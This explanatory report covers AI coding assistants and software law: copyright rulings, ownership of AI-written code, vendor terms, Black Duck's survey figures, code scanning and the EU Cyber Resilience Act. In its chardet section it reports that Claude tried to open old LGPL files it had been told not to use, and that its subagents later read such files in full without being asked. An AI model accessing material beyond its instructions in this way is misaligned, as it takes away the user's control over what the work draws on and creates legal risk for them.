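Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, called the decision a big win for programmers and internet users. Mullin writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case. Programmers who want credit for code that Copilot reproduces may disagree.

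The decision offers the invoicing company little protection. The complaint included no claim of ordinary copyright infringement, so the court did not decide whether Copilot's output infringes or whether a company may ship it. Two breach of contract claims also remained in the case.

Anthropic cited the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. GitHub* ruling the next day against a similar DMCA claim by music publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The publishers claim rights in song lyrics, which courts have so far examined more closely than code.

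### Whether a model contains copies

European courts have disagreed about whether a model that can reproduce a work also contains a copy of it. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, in a case about lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. The court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics and that the output also infringed copyright. It held OpenAI responsible for the output, rather than the users, who had typed only simple requests.

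German law permits some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court did not apply this exception to lyrics that stay in a model after training, because storing a work is more than analysing it.

A week earlier, the English High Court had reached the opposite conclusion about images, holding in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. The courts may have disagreed partly because the German court had lyrics that the model had reproduced almost unchanged, whereas Getty's case on this point concerned the model itself.

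The German decision is not yet final. OpenAI's appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when the same court ruled largely for GEMA against the music generator Suno, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026) on the music site laut.de. The court barred Suno from copying certain songs or training on them without permission, but that judgment was not final either.

The question matters to companies that run models themselves. If a model contains a copy of a GPL library, a company that downloads the model makes another copy, even if nobody ever asks the model for the library. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find a copy only when the work is straightforward to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the cases they discuss, though he had no clients by July 2026. Under the test they expect, the answer could differ for each library in a model's training data. Some Claude models have reproduced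 public projects almost completely, which would be useful evidence that those models contain copies of those projects, but not of the thousands of others.

US courts have mostly considered training instead. In 2025 two California judges held that training language models on books was fair use, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In one of those cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the writers who sued did not allege that the model gave users infringing copies, so the decision does not cover an assistant that gives users such copies. The judge in the other case stressed that the writers had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books.

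Thomson Reuters did better against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a competing legal research tool on Thomson Reuters' material. Thomson Reuters won in the trial court in 2025 and again on appeal. The appeal court emphasised that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Even if a vendor wins a lawsuit over training, its customers don't gain the right to distribute a recognisable copy of someone else's code.

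### Who owns code that an AI wrote

US copyright protects only what a human author created. A federal appeals court in Washington confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had tried to register copyright in a picture, listing his AI system as its only author. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal a year later.

Thaler's case was easy because he named no human author. The court did not decide how much a person must contribute when using AI, and most developers contribute something. They describe the feature, reject a first attempt, rename a variable and join the result to existing code.

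The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that, with the technology then available, prompts alone do not make the user an author because they do not give enough control over the expression. The same prompt can produce quite different results, and repeating it until a good one appears does not change this. A person can still own text they wrote that remains visible in the output, their own creative changes, and a creative selection or arrangement of AI-generated parts.

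Selecting and arranging parts can be enough for copyright protection, even when AI made all of them. According to Daily Journal's *Courts grapple with copyright limits as AI training lawsuits surge*, the Copyright Office first refused to register an AI-generated image called *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, but accepted it after the applicant showed that they had controlled where each piece was placed.

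The result for software is harder to predict. If a developer asks for an export button and accepts 400 lines of AI-written code unchanged, the company probably owns none of those lines. It may own a detailed specification that the developer wrote, but the code is a separate text. If the developer rewrites a hundred lines, the company can claim the creative parts of the rewriting. Routine repairs may add nothing the company can claim, since efficiency or the programming language often dictates them. The rest of the program, which people wrote, stays protected in any case.

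Ownership can matter in a lawsuit, because an American company must normally register its work before suing for infringement. The Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from their claim. A company that cannot tell which parts its developers wrote may have trouble completing the application or defending it if a defendant challenges it. This supports Black Duck's advice to keep records better than its audit figures do.

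The practical loss may be small for a company that keeps its source code secret. Competitors have no access to the code, and trade secret law and employment contracts, which do not depend on a human author, still forbid staff to take it with them. These protections help much less once the code is public, so the problem is greater for open-source projects and for products that run their source code in the customer's browser.

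In the European Union, copyright protects a program only if it is its author's own intellectual creation, which requires free and creative choices by a person. The result is probably close to the American one, though national courts decide individual cases. The United Kingdom has an unusual 1988 law that gives the copyright in a work without a human author to the person who made the arrangements necessary for it. This protection lasts 50 years.

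On its face, this rule would protect code that a British company's AI agent wrote. But the work must still be original, and courts now usually judge originality by looking for a person's creative choices, which a work with no human author lacks. In late 2024 the government asked the public whether it should abolish the rule.

### The rewriting of chardet

A 2026 dispute over chardet, a small Python library, combined both problems. Chardet guesses which character encoding a text file uses, so that other programs can display it correctly. Mark Pilgrim wrote the Python version in 2006, based on code from Mozilla, and published it under the LGPL. Dan Blanchard took over maintaining it in 2012. Chardet now has over 130 million downloads a month.

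Blanchard wanted Python's developers to include chardet in the language's standard library, but its licence, the LGPL, was an obstacle. According to LWN, he wrote in 2021 that he would relicense the code if he could. In early March 2026 he released version 7.0.0, which Claude had written in five days, under the MIT licence. It kept the old name and public functions, so other programs could use it without changes.

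According to Willison's history of the dispute, Pilgrim returned to the public internet after years away to object, under the title "No right to relicense this project". Pilgrim argued that it didn't matter whether the code was a complete rewrite, because the people responsible had long been exposed to the original.

Companies that want to imitate a program safely often use a clean room. One team studies the original and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the original writes new code from the description. Blanchard concedes that his process only approximated this. He had maintained the old code for over a decade, and Claude had been trained on it. When he asked Claude to describe the old design from memory, it explained most of the structure but got some details wrong and left out several parts.

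Blanchard told Claude not to look at the old code or use any LGPL source, and he blocked its first attempts to open the old files. He later directed it to a few files he had written himself. Claude's subagents, extra copies of the model that handle parts of a task, also read old files in full without his asking. The most important was a 567-line file from the old detector. When they read it, Claude had already written the new detection engine, and Blanchard was adding features for compatibility. The version history attributes 510 of the 567 lines to him and 32 to Pilgrim.

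His main evidence is a comparison of different versions with JPlag, the plagiarism detector that researchers also used to test ChatGPT.

| Versions compared | Average similarity | Maximum similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% |

The average of 0.04% is weaker evidence than it seems, because version 6.0.0 had an average similarity of only 3.30% to its predecessor even though it kept the old design and 1,207 of Pilgrim's lines. Version 6.0.0 also added about 250,000 lines of automatically generated tables, which probably diluted the average. The maximum score is more informative, because it measures the matches against the smaller program. It was 80% for 6.0.0 and 1.3% for 7.0.0. The comparison with Pilgrim's version 1.0 also showed almost nothing in common.

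A program can infringe by copying another's detailed structure without its text, and JPlag may miss that. In response, Blanchard says the old program ran many detectors side by side and chose the most confident one, while the new one passes the text through twelve steps that gradually narrow the possibilities. The measurements and the description are both his own, but he has published the records of his sessions with Claude.

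The law is more favourable to Blanchard than the clean-room standard suggests. A clean room is good evidence that nobody copied, but no rule requires one. Both Blanchard and Claude had access to the original, so the case would depend on whether the new code contains protected expression from it. Keeping the same public functions would probably not infringe copyright by itself. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that Google's reuse of the names and layout of Java functions was fair use.

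Richard Fontana, a lawyer who helped write version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the new version of the software to carry that licence. In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted, he noted that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified any protected material from the old versions in the new one. This was an informal opinion, but it is notable because Fontana helped write the licence that Blanchard wanted to stop using.

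Pilgrim's objection is stronger as a complaint about how open source should work. Copyleft works partly because rewriting a useful library takes a long time. If an agent can do it in five days, a company that dislikes a licence may rewrite the library rather than share its own code. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* accepts the rewrite but argues that Blanchard should have released it as a separate project. By keeping the name, he changed the licence for everyone who installed the update, including people who had contributed to chardet because it was copyleft.

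Blanchard's rights are uncertain too. If his requirements and corrections did not make him the author of the code that Claude wrote, nobody may own much of version 7.0.0. The MIT licence's requirement to give credit would then have no legal force for that part, though users could copy it freely either way. If a court instead found that the new version copied Pilgrim's code, Blanchard could not have offered that code under MIT, and every company that relied on the new licence would have a licence conflict that its scanner did not show.

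### What vendors promise their customers

Black Duck says in OSSRA 2026 that vendors of coding assistants typically disclaim liability for the code their tools generate. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 legal documents for nine such tools, as they stood in February 2026. The vendors generally let users own the output, but OpenAI and Anthropic transfer only the rights they have, "if any". A vendor cannot transfer a copyright that does not exist, or one that belongs to font-reader's authors.

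The terms differ more on who pays if something goes wrong. Some include an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses from certain legal claims. In several of them, the user makes this promise to the vendor.

| Tool or vendor | Terms in Treude's study |
|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Users must ensure that suggestions do not infringe anyone's rights |
| Anthropic, consumer terms | Use is at the user's own risk; liability is limited to $100 or the amount paid, whichever is greater |
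| Cursor | Users indemnify the vendor for claims over legal violations or content they submit |
| JetBrains AI | Users indemnify the vendor for claims over their inputs and outputs |
| OpenAI, enterprise customers | OpenAI indemnifies the customer for claims over output, with exceptions |

Black Duck is right about the terms for individual users. A developer at the invoicing company who uses a personal account would probably have no protection if the assistant copied font-reader, and might owe the vendor money. The vendors also disclaim responsibility for errors, so a company cannot expect compensation for insecure code.

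The claim is too broad for business customers. Besides OpenAI, Microsoft has promised since 2023 to defend customers who pay for Copilot against copyright claims over its output. Anthropic soon made a similar promise to its commercial customers, but Treude studied only its consumer terms. Companies that buy assistants centrally may therefore get far better protection than their developers would get from personal accounts.

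These promises have conditions. OpenAI's excludes customers who switched off or ignored its filters, citations or safety features, and does not cover test versions of its products. Microsoft also requires customers to use its filters. A company that disables a filter because it interrupts developers could lose protection for the code the filter would have caught. Vendors also commonly exclude claims that arise from the customer's changes to the output or from combining it with other software. Nearly all useful code is changed or combined in these ways, so the exact wording of the exclusions matters.

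An indemnity also covers only certain losses. Suppose a buyer's auditors find the sixty lines from font-reader just before the invoicing company's sale. Nobody has sued, so the vendor usually has no claim to defend. The company still has to replace the code, and the buyer may delay the deal or reduce the price, but the indemnity normally wouldn't cover any of those losses.

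## How organisations check AI-written code

A flawed library or a copied GPL function does little harm if the company finds it before release. Black Duck's argument therefore depends on its last step, the claim that companies have not expanded their checks to match the code they now produce. Nearly all the evidence for this claim comes from surveys, and companies that sell security tools paid for most of those surveys.

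### What companies say they check

UserEvidence, a research firm that vendors pay to run surveys, surveyed 540 software security leaders and practitioners for Black Duck in 2025. Black Duck reported that 76% of respondents check AI-written code for security risks, 56% for quality problems, and 54% for intellectual property (IP) and licence problems. Only 24% check for all of these.

If companies decided on each of the three checks independently, about 23% would do all of them (0.76 × 0.56 × 0.54), which is almost exactly the reported figure. This is odd because one would expect companies that do one check to be more likely to do the others, which would make the overlap larger. Perhaps many respondents knew only about their own team's work. A security manager, for example, may not know whether the legal department looks for GPL code.

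The 24% figure also excludes companies that test security thoroughly but don't check licences. Yet Black Duck's press release, reproduced in *Black Duck Report Reveals Software Supply Chains Vulnerable* (Seals, 2025), describes it as the share of companies with comprehensive strategies to "secure" AI-written code.

Black Duck gives no matching figures for human-written code. If only 24% of companies fully check that code too, AI did not create the gap in checking, though it may increase the amount of code that is not fully checked. Black Duck's *Balancing AI Usage and Risk in 2025* (2025) suggests that the gap is general. Censuswide surveyed 1,001 software and security professionals for the report in July and August 2025. About 62% said that their organisations run security tests on no more than 60% of their projects, whoever wrote the code.

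Black Duck reports that 94% of respondents to that survey were at least "slightly confident" that they could keep assistants from introducing open-source code with troublesome licences, and 37% were very confident. This is hard to reconcile with the other survey, in which barely half checked AI-written code for licences at all.

In March 2026 UserEvidence asked 831 people, over half of them executives or senior leaders, how their organisations control coding assistants. Black Duck, which also paid for this survey, emphasises that only 30% reported full governance, meaning formal approval, central management and active monitoring. Another 44% reported approval policies but limited monitoring, so about three quarters had some formal policy. Black Duck credits full governance with better productivity, but executives who are proud of their company's AI programme might rate both highly.

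Other surveys use looser or stricter definitions. In one by the security company Checkmarx, only 29% of companies had any AI governance, according to *DevLicOps*, a framework for managing licence risks (Sharma, Wright and colleagues, 2025).

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, published *State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). But ActiveState, which sells vetted open-source packages, says in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than Security Can Review It* (2026) that it sponsored and contributed to the study.

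According to Goodtech's *L'IA produit du code plus vite que la sécurité* (2026), 58% of organisations ship software faster than reviewers can check it, and 60% report more outside packages because of AI. Teams check transitive dependencies only about half the time. These figures are respondents' impressions of their own organisations. A team that can't review everything before shipping may still review the risky parts, so Goodtech overstates the finding when it describes the 58% as shipping code blind.

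Abby Kearns, ActiveState's chief executive, told Goodtech that AI assistants choose companies' dependencies as well as write code. They do, but perhaps less often than her comment suggests, since agents added a new dependency in only 1.3% of the GitHub pull requests that Twist and Zhang examined. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) highlights another burden, keeping components up to date.

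### Why the figures for AI use differ

In Black Duck's publications, the reported share of organisations that use AI ranges from 57% to 97%. The surveys reached different people, and Black Duck did not always count the same answers as AI use.

| Figure | Survey | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | Probably Censuswide, July–August 2025 (1,001 people) | Probably agreement that assistants add security risks |
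| 67% | The same | Use at least a few times a month |
| 85% | The same | The 67%, plus rare or experimental use |
| 89% | Censuswide, June 2025 (785 people in embedded software) | Organisations using coding assistants |
| 95% | UserEvidence, 2025 (540 people) | Organisations using AI tools for software development |
| 97% | UserEvidence, March 2026 (831 people) | Respondents actively using coding assistants |

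The download page for OSSRA 2026, Black Duck's *When development outpaces security* (2026), gives the 57% figure without a source. The figure is probably a mistake. In the larger Censuswide survey, 56.55% of respondents agreed that assistants had introduced security risks or made problems harder to detect, and someone may have mislabelled that result.

The 67% and 85% come from a question about how often "you or your team" use coding assistants. Neither figure includes the 11% who chose a separate answer for use without permission. Adding that 11% to the 85% gives 96%, so the 97% in March 2026 is little evidence that use has grown. The later survey also covered mostly technology companies with at least 500 employees.

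Another result from this question was that 44% used assistants several times a week or more. In OSSRA 2026, Black Duck treats this as a figure for developers, but only 79 of the 1,001 respondents had the job title developer or programmer, while 237 were chief information security officers.

A separate 97% figure in OSSRA 2026 is the share of respondents who used open-source AI models in any software they built, including internal tools. Only 39% used them in commercial products.

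### Use without permission

Black Duck gives four figures for "shadow AI", the use of AI tools without the employer's approval. One of them, 11%, is the share of respondents in the larger Censuswide survey (107 people) who chose "unverified/unmonitored usage without permission". This answer is ambiguous because a company can permit a tool without monitoring it. The figure may also be too low, since someone who used an unapproved assistant every day could have chosen "constantly" instead.

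In a survey on embedded software, Black Duck (2025) reported that developers at 18% of the companies used AI tools against company policy.

The other two figures cover only companies that prohibit assistants. OSSRA 2026 reports that 71% of these companies acknowledge that developers use assistants anyway. Black Duck (2026) gives the figure as 76% in the announcement. Black Duck does not name the survey behind either number.

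The 71% could have come from the frequency question. Another 44 people answered "never/not permitted", and 107 is 71% of the 151 who gave one of these two answers. But this would be a poor way to count companies that ban assistants, because some teams are allowed to use them but never do, and some companies have no policy.

The embedded survey fits the wording better. About a quarter of its respondents' organisations prohibited assistants, and Black Duck wrote that 75% of those admitted that developers used them anyway. In the accompanying interview, Black Duck researcher Corey Hamilton put the share at about 70%. If 18% of organisations knew of forbidden use and 25% had a ban, the share could be anywhere from 69% to 76% because of rounding, so both published figures may describe the same answers.

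A company counts towards these figures even if only one developer breaks the rule, so the figures do not show that most developers ignore bans or that bans fail to reduce the use of AI.

### Filters and tags

The first check happens inside the assistant. GitHub's filter for Copilot compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub. Depending on the settings, it hides a match or shows the developer where the matching code appears. GitHub says fewer than 1% of suggestions match.

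If the assistant reproduced sixty lines of font-reader exactly, the filter would probably catch them. It could miss them if the assistant renamed the variables, or if font-reader were hosted somewhere other than GitHub. The filter can also hide harmless code that thousands of projects share. GitHub's 1% figure is how often the filter finds a match, so it doesn't include the copies the filter misses.

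The filter takes almost no effort to switch on, and some vendors require it before they will cover copyright claims against a customer. But Sharma and colleagues warn that users can easily get around such filters, and that an assistant may give more generic suggestions with a filter on.

Once a developer accepts the code, the company can tag it as AI-written. The tag shows reviewers where to look for faults and helps the company work out later which parts it can claim copyright in. In the March 2026 survey, 40% of respondents said their tools tagged AI-written code automatically, and 38% relied on developers to note it by hand. Another 16% used an outside tool to detect AI-written code, and 7% did not track it systematically.

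Automatic tags take little effort but are crude. Claude Code, for example, normally names Claude as co-author of the commits it makes. That label covers the whole commit, even if a developer rewrote half of it. Code pasted from a chat window has no tag unless the developer adds one, and a developer using a forbidden assistant has a good reason not to add it.

Of the organisations that said they had full governance, 17% relied on manual notes, as did 43% of those with policies but limited monitoring. Outside detection tools do not work well because finished code often contains no reliable sign of whether AI wrote it, and Black Duck's own auditors cannot tell either.

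### Human review

A human reviewer can notice problems that most scanners do not look for. For example, the reviewer may know that an invoicing program already has a PDF library and does not need another, or realise that a new export function would let one customer see another's invoices.

Reviewers are much worse at recognising copied code. A reviewer who has never read font-reader has no reason to suspect that sixty lines came from it, and many who did suspect it would not know what to do. Sharma and colleagues cite a survey of 574 developers in which only 68 had any formal training in copyright law or the legal side of AI-written code, and only 16 had received it from their employer.

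Review also takes the most labour of any check. Firms in Chen and Stratton's data spent an estimated 43% more labour on it after adopting agents. According to Goodtech, ActiveState estimates that an engineer at a large company spends 139 hours a year reworking AI-written code. That is under three hours a week, or about a third of the eight hours that Black Duck's respondents thought they saved.

A third of security chiefs in another survey still relied on manual review before launch, according to *The AI coding boom is creating security headaches for organizations* (Udinmwen, 2026).

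Companies could give some of this work to AI. In the March 2026 survey, 86% of respondents thought an AI should check AI-written code for security flaws, and 30% would use the same model that wrote it. Using the same model is better than no review, since agents in the ETH Zurich experiments recognised the flaw in about 70% of their own insecure C and C++ solutions. But a company that relied on one model for both jobs would ship the flaws that the model missed.

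### Scanning for components and copied code

Manifest scanning is quick enough to run on every change. In the invoicing program, it would usually find font-reader as well as pdf-writer, because most package managers keep a lock file, which lists the version of every package they installed, including transitive dependencies.

Black Duck warns that tools that read only manifests miss 16% of components, the share that its auditors had to find by other means. The true share could be higher, since the auditors can count only the components they find.

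But Black Duck is wrong to suggest that transitive dependencies are a large part of what such tools miss. By its own figures, 64% of components are transitive and only 16% needed deeper analysis. Even if all of that 16% were transitive, automated methods must have found at least three quarters of the transitive dependencies (48 of the 64 percentage points). A tool that reads only the developer's own manifest, not the lock file, would miss far more.

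It is unclear how many companies scan their code at all. In the larger Censuswide survey, software composition analysis was the most common type of security-testing tool, but only 34% of respondents said they used it. Black Duck nevertheless calls it standard practice among makers of embedded software, of whom 39% scan with every build and about the same share scan on every pull request. Some respondents may have scanners built into other tools without knowing it.

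The main drawback is the time people spend on useless alerts, such as duplicates and false alarms. Black Duck reports that 72% of respondents consider a significant part of their security results noise, but this figure covers only those who put the noise at 21% to 60% of results. Another 23% put it higher, so 95% thought that more than a fifth of their results were noise. The average is about 47% if we take the middle of each range. These are estimates from memory for all kinds of security testing, so the rate for component scanners could be quite different.

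Continuous, automatic monitoring may help companies fix vulnerabilities faster. In the survey of 540 people, 60% of the 294 whose organisations monitor their software automatically said they fix critical vulnerabilities within a day, compared with 45% of all respondents, which implies about 27% among the others. Companies that pay for monitoring probably also have more people to make repairs, so monitoring may explain only part of the difference.

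Snippet matching can use a larger database and compare longer passages than the filter, so it could find the sixty lines from font-reader that the filter missed. In the embedded survey, 54% of companies said they scan copied snippets for licence obligations.

Snippet matching probably misses most thoroughly rewritten code. When Meeus and colleagues tested their largest model, comparing text missed 92% of the functions that behaved like the originals. Snippet matching can also report too many matches, each of which someone has to review. About nine in ten of CodeGenLink's matches were correct when a copy had to cover at least half of the generated code. A lower threshold would find more copies but also more coincidences. A company could reasonably examine long matches and ignore those of a few lines, which Sharma and colleagues think are unlikely to cause legal trouble, though Black Duck takes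 a stricter view.

Black Duck sells software for both kinds of scanning. OSSRA 2026 lists what organisations need, including deeper analysis than manifests allow and security advisories beyond CVE records, then presents products with these features. The advice may be sound, but Black Duck does not show that companies using its scanners have fewer vulnerabilities or conflicts than similar companies using other tools. Some of OSSRA's other advice, such as switching on the assistant's filter and keeping records of AI-written code, requires no purchase.

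### The SBOM

An SBOM combines the scan results. When researchers announce a flaw in font-reader, the invoicing company can search its SBOMs instead of scanning every product again. Customers with a copy can do the same. An SBOM lists only what the scans found, so one made from manifests alone would omit copied code.

In the embedded software survey, 71% of organisations said they produce SBOMs, more often because customers or partners required it (39%) than because of industry regulation (32%). Yet Black Duck's auditors find that most companies up for sale cannot easily produce one. This may be because makers of embedded software often supply car and machine manufacturers that insist on documentation, while companies up for sale are typically smaller software companies. Some respondents may also have counted a rough list of libraries as an SBOM.

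An SBOM normally lists components but doesn't record who wrote each line, so it does not replace tags. It can also repeat a wrong licence. If the invoicing program used chardet 7.0.0, its SBOM would list the library under MIT without noting the dispute over Claude's rewrite. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises companies to check whether anyone has relicensed their components through an AI rewrite. A company with 1,180 components could hardly investigate them all, but it could check libraries whose licence has recently changed.

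A company with good scans can produce an SBOM easily, but keeping it accurate takes more work because every update can change the list. Few people outside the company can tell whether the SBOM is right.

### Permission, restriction and prohibition

Few technology companies now ban coding assistants. In the March 2026 survey, about 1% of respondents said their organisations did not allow them. In the embedded survey nine months earlier, about 25% of organisations had a ban, and 39% let only certain developers use assistants. Those organisations make software for cars, machines and medical devices, so the difference may have more to do with industry than with time.

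A ban on AI coding tools is simple to explain, and it can keep confidential code off an AI vendor's servers and avoid doubts about ownership. Black Duck argues that a ban leads developers to use AI secretly, without tagging the code or choosing an approved tool. This is probably true of some developers, but a company would have to weigh the harm from secret use against the larger amount of open use that a ban prevents. The surveys do not measure either.

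Restricting where developers can use AI assistants is a compromise. Sharma and colleagues suggest stricter rules for a company's most important code than for minor parts. The invoicing company might let assistants write tests and internal tools but not the tax calculations that distinguish its product. It would then lose less if the AI-written parts turned out to have no copyright protection. Someone has to decide which code is important, though, and developers may not always follow the rule.

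Open-source projects accept code from strangers, and many require contributors to sign the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence.

| Project | Policy on AI-written contributions | Main reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Permitted | A person must review the code, sign the certificate and take responsibility |
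| Fedora, a Linux distribution (2025) | Permitted | Contributors are responsible and should disclose significant use |
| NetBSD, an operating system (2024) | Prohibited without written approval from its core team | The project presumes that the code has licence problems |
| QEMU, which imitates one computer on another (2025) | Prohibited | Contributors may be unable to sign the certificate honestly |
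| Gentoo, a Linux distribution (2024) | Prohibited | Copyright, quality and ethical concerns |

The kernel's developers forbid an AI agent to sign the certificate, since only a person can make a legal promise. They also ask contributors to name the tool in a line beginning "Assisted-by". Contributors judge for themselves whether they can sign. QEMU relies on the same certificate, but its maintainers reached the opposite conclusion because they doubted that anyone could know enough about the origin of AI-written code to sign the certificate.

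The research on copying gives some support to both. Assistants seldom reproduce a recognisable passage in ordinary work, so a contributor who reviews a small repair to a driver can sign with reasonable confidence. But a project that accepts thousands of AI-written changes will probably receive a few copies, and these could be difficult to remove years later, once other code depends on them.

Another reason to restrict AI is to save maintainers' time, especially since Zorz reports that many projects lack reliable funding for maintenance. Requiring contributors to disclose AI use does not reduce the number of submissions, but a ban might. A ban also lets maintainers reject obvious AI submissions without a long discussion. However, it turns away useful fixes, and it depends on contributors' honesty as much as disclosure does, because maintainers usually cannot prove whether AI wrote the code.

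### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act will legally require companies that sell in the European Union to carry out some of these checks. It covers most products that are or contain software, wherever the maker is based and whether the code was written by people or by AI. The regulation entered into force on 10 December 2024. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and its main requirements will apply from 11 December 2027.

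Under Article 14, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national security-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents. These duties also cover products that were already on the market.

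A vulnerability is "actively exploited" if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The regulation separately defines an "exploitable" vulnerability as one that an attacker could effectively use under practical conditions. OSSRA 2026 uses the correct term at first but then confuses the two, and it also gets some other details wrong.

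| Subject | Black Duck's summary | The regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the 24-hour warning | "Actively exploited", then "known to be exploitable", for instance because demonstration code exists | Reliable evidence of actual malicious use |
| Start of the 72 hours | When the company confirms that its product may be exploitable | When the manufacturer learns of the active exploitation |
| Who must report to the authorities under Article 14 | Manufacturers, distributors and importers | Manufacturers and, to a limited extent, open-source stewards |
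| Condition of a new product | No known vulnerabilities | No known exploitable vulnerabilities |
| How long security updates stay available | 10 years after support ends | At least 10 years after each update's release, or until support ends if that is later |

The first error matters most. Suppose a researcher publishes code that demonstrates an attack on font-reader, but nobody has used it against a real system. By Black Duck's account, the invoicing company would have 24 hours to report the vulnerability. Under the regulation, reporting it would be voluntary. Since attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, a company following Black Duck's account might send many unnecessary reports.

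In the OSSRA report, 87% of codebases had known vulnerabilities, but some of these are not exploitable because they are in code that the product never runs. The figure therefore does not mean that 87% of products would be illegal to sell in 2027. However, the manufacturer would need to establish that each such vulnerability is not exploitable, which could be a lot of work for a product with hundreds of them.

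From December 2027, a manufacturer must draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format that covers at least the product's top-level dependencies. The invoicing company would have to list pdf-writer but could leave out font-reader. Black Duck describes this minimum correctly and recommends including transitive dependencies as well. The manufacturer does not have to publish the SBOM, but market surveillance authorities can ask for it.

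A company that lists only the minimum would still have to deal with flaws in font-reader, because the duty to handle vulnerabilities covers the whole product. It also has to take due care when choosing outside components and tell a component's maintainers about any vulnerability it finds there. Support must normally last at least five years, so a library that nobody maintains could become expensive because the company may have to repair it itself.

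Black Duck argues that the 24-hour deadline makes an accurate SBOM necessary. An SBOM would help a manufacturer find which of its products contain a flawed library. But the deadline runs from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation, so the reporting rule alone does not require it to keep a complete inventory. The later requirements come closer to requiring one, because they include the SBOM and regular security tests.

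A manufacturer that breaks the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. The regulation generally doesn't cover volunteers who publish a library non-commercially. Foundations and other organisations that support commercially important open source can count as open-source stewards, which have lighter duties and face no fines.

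The regulation also leaves out many of the programs in Black Duck's sample. It applies if the invoicing company sells a program that customers install, but generally not if customers only use the program through a web browser, although other EU security law may apply. The regulation also covers an online service that an installed product needs in order to work, so if the company offered a phone app for scanning receipts, the rules could cover the part of its servers that the app depends on.
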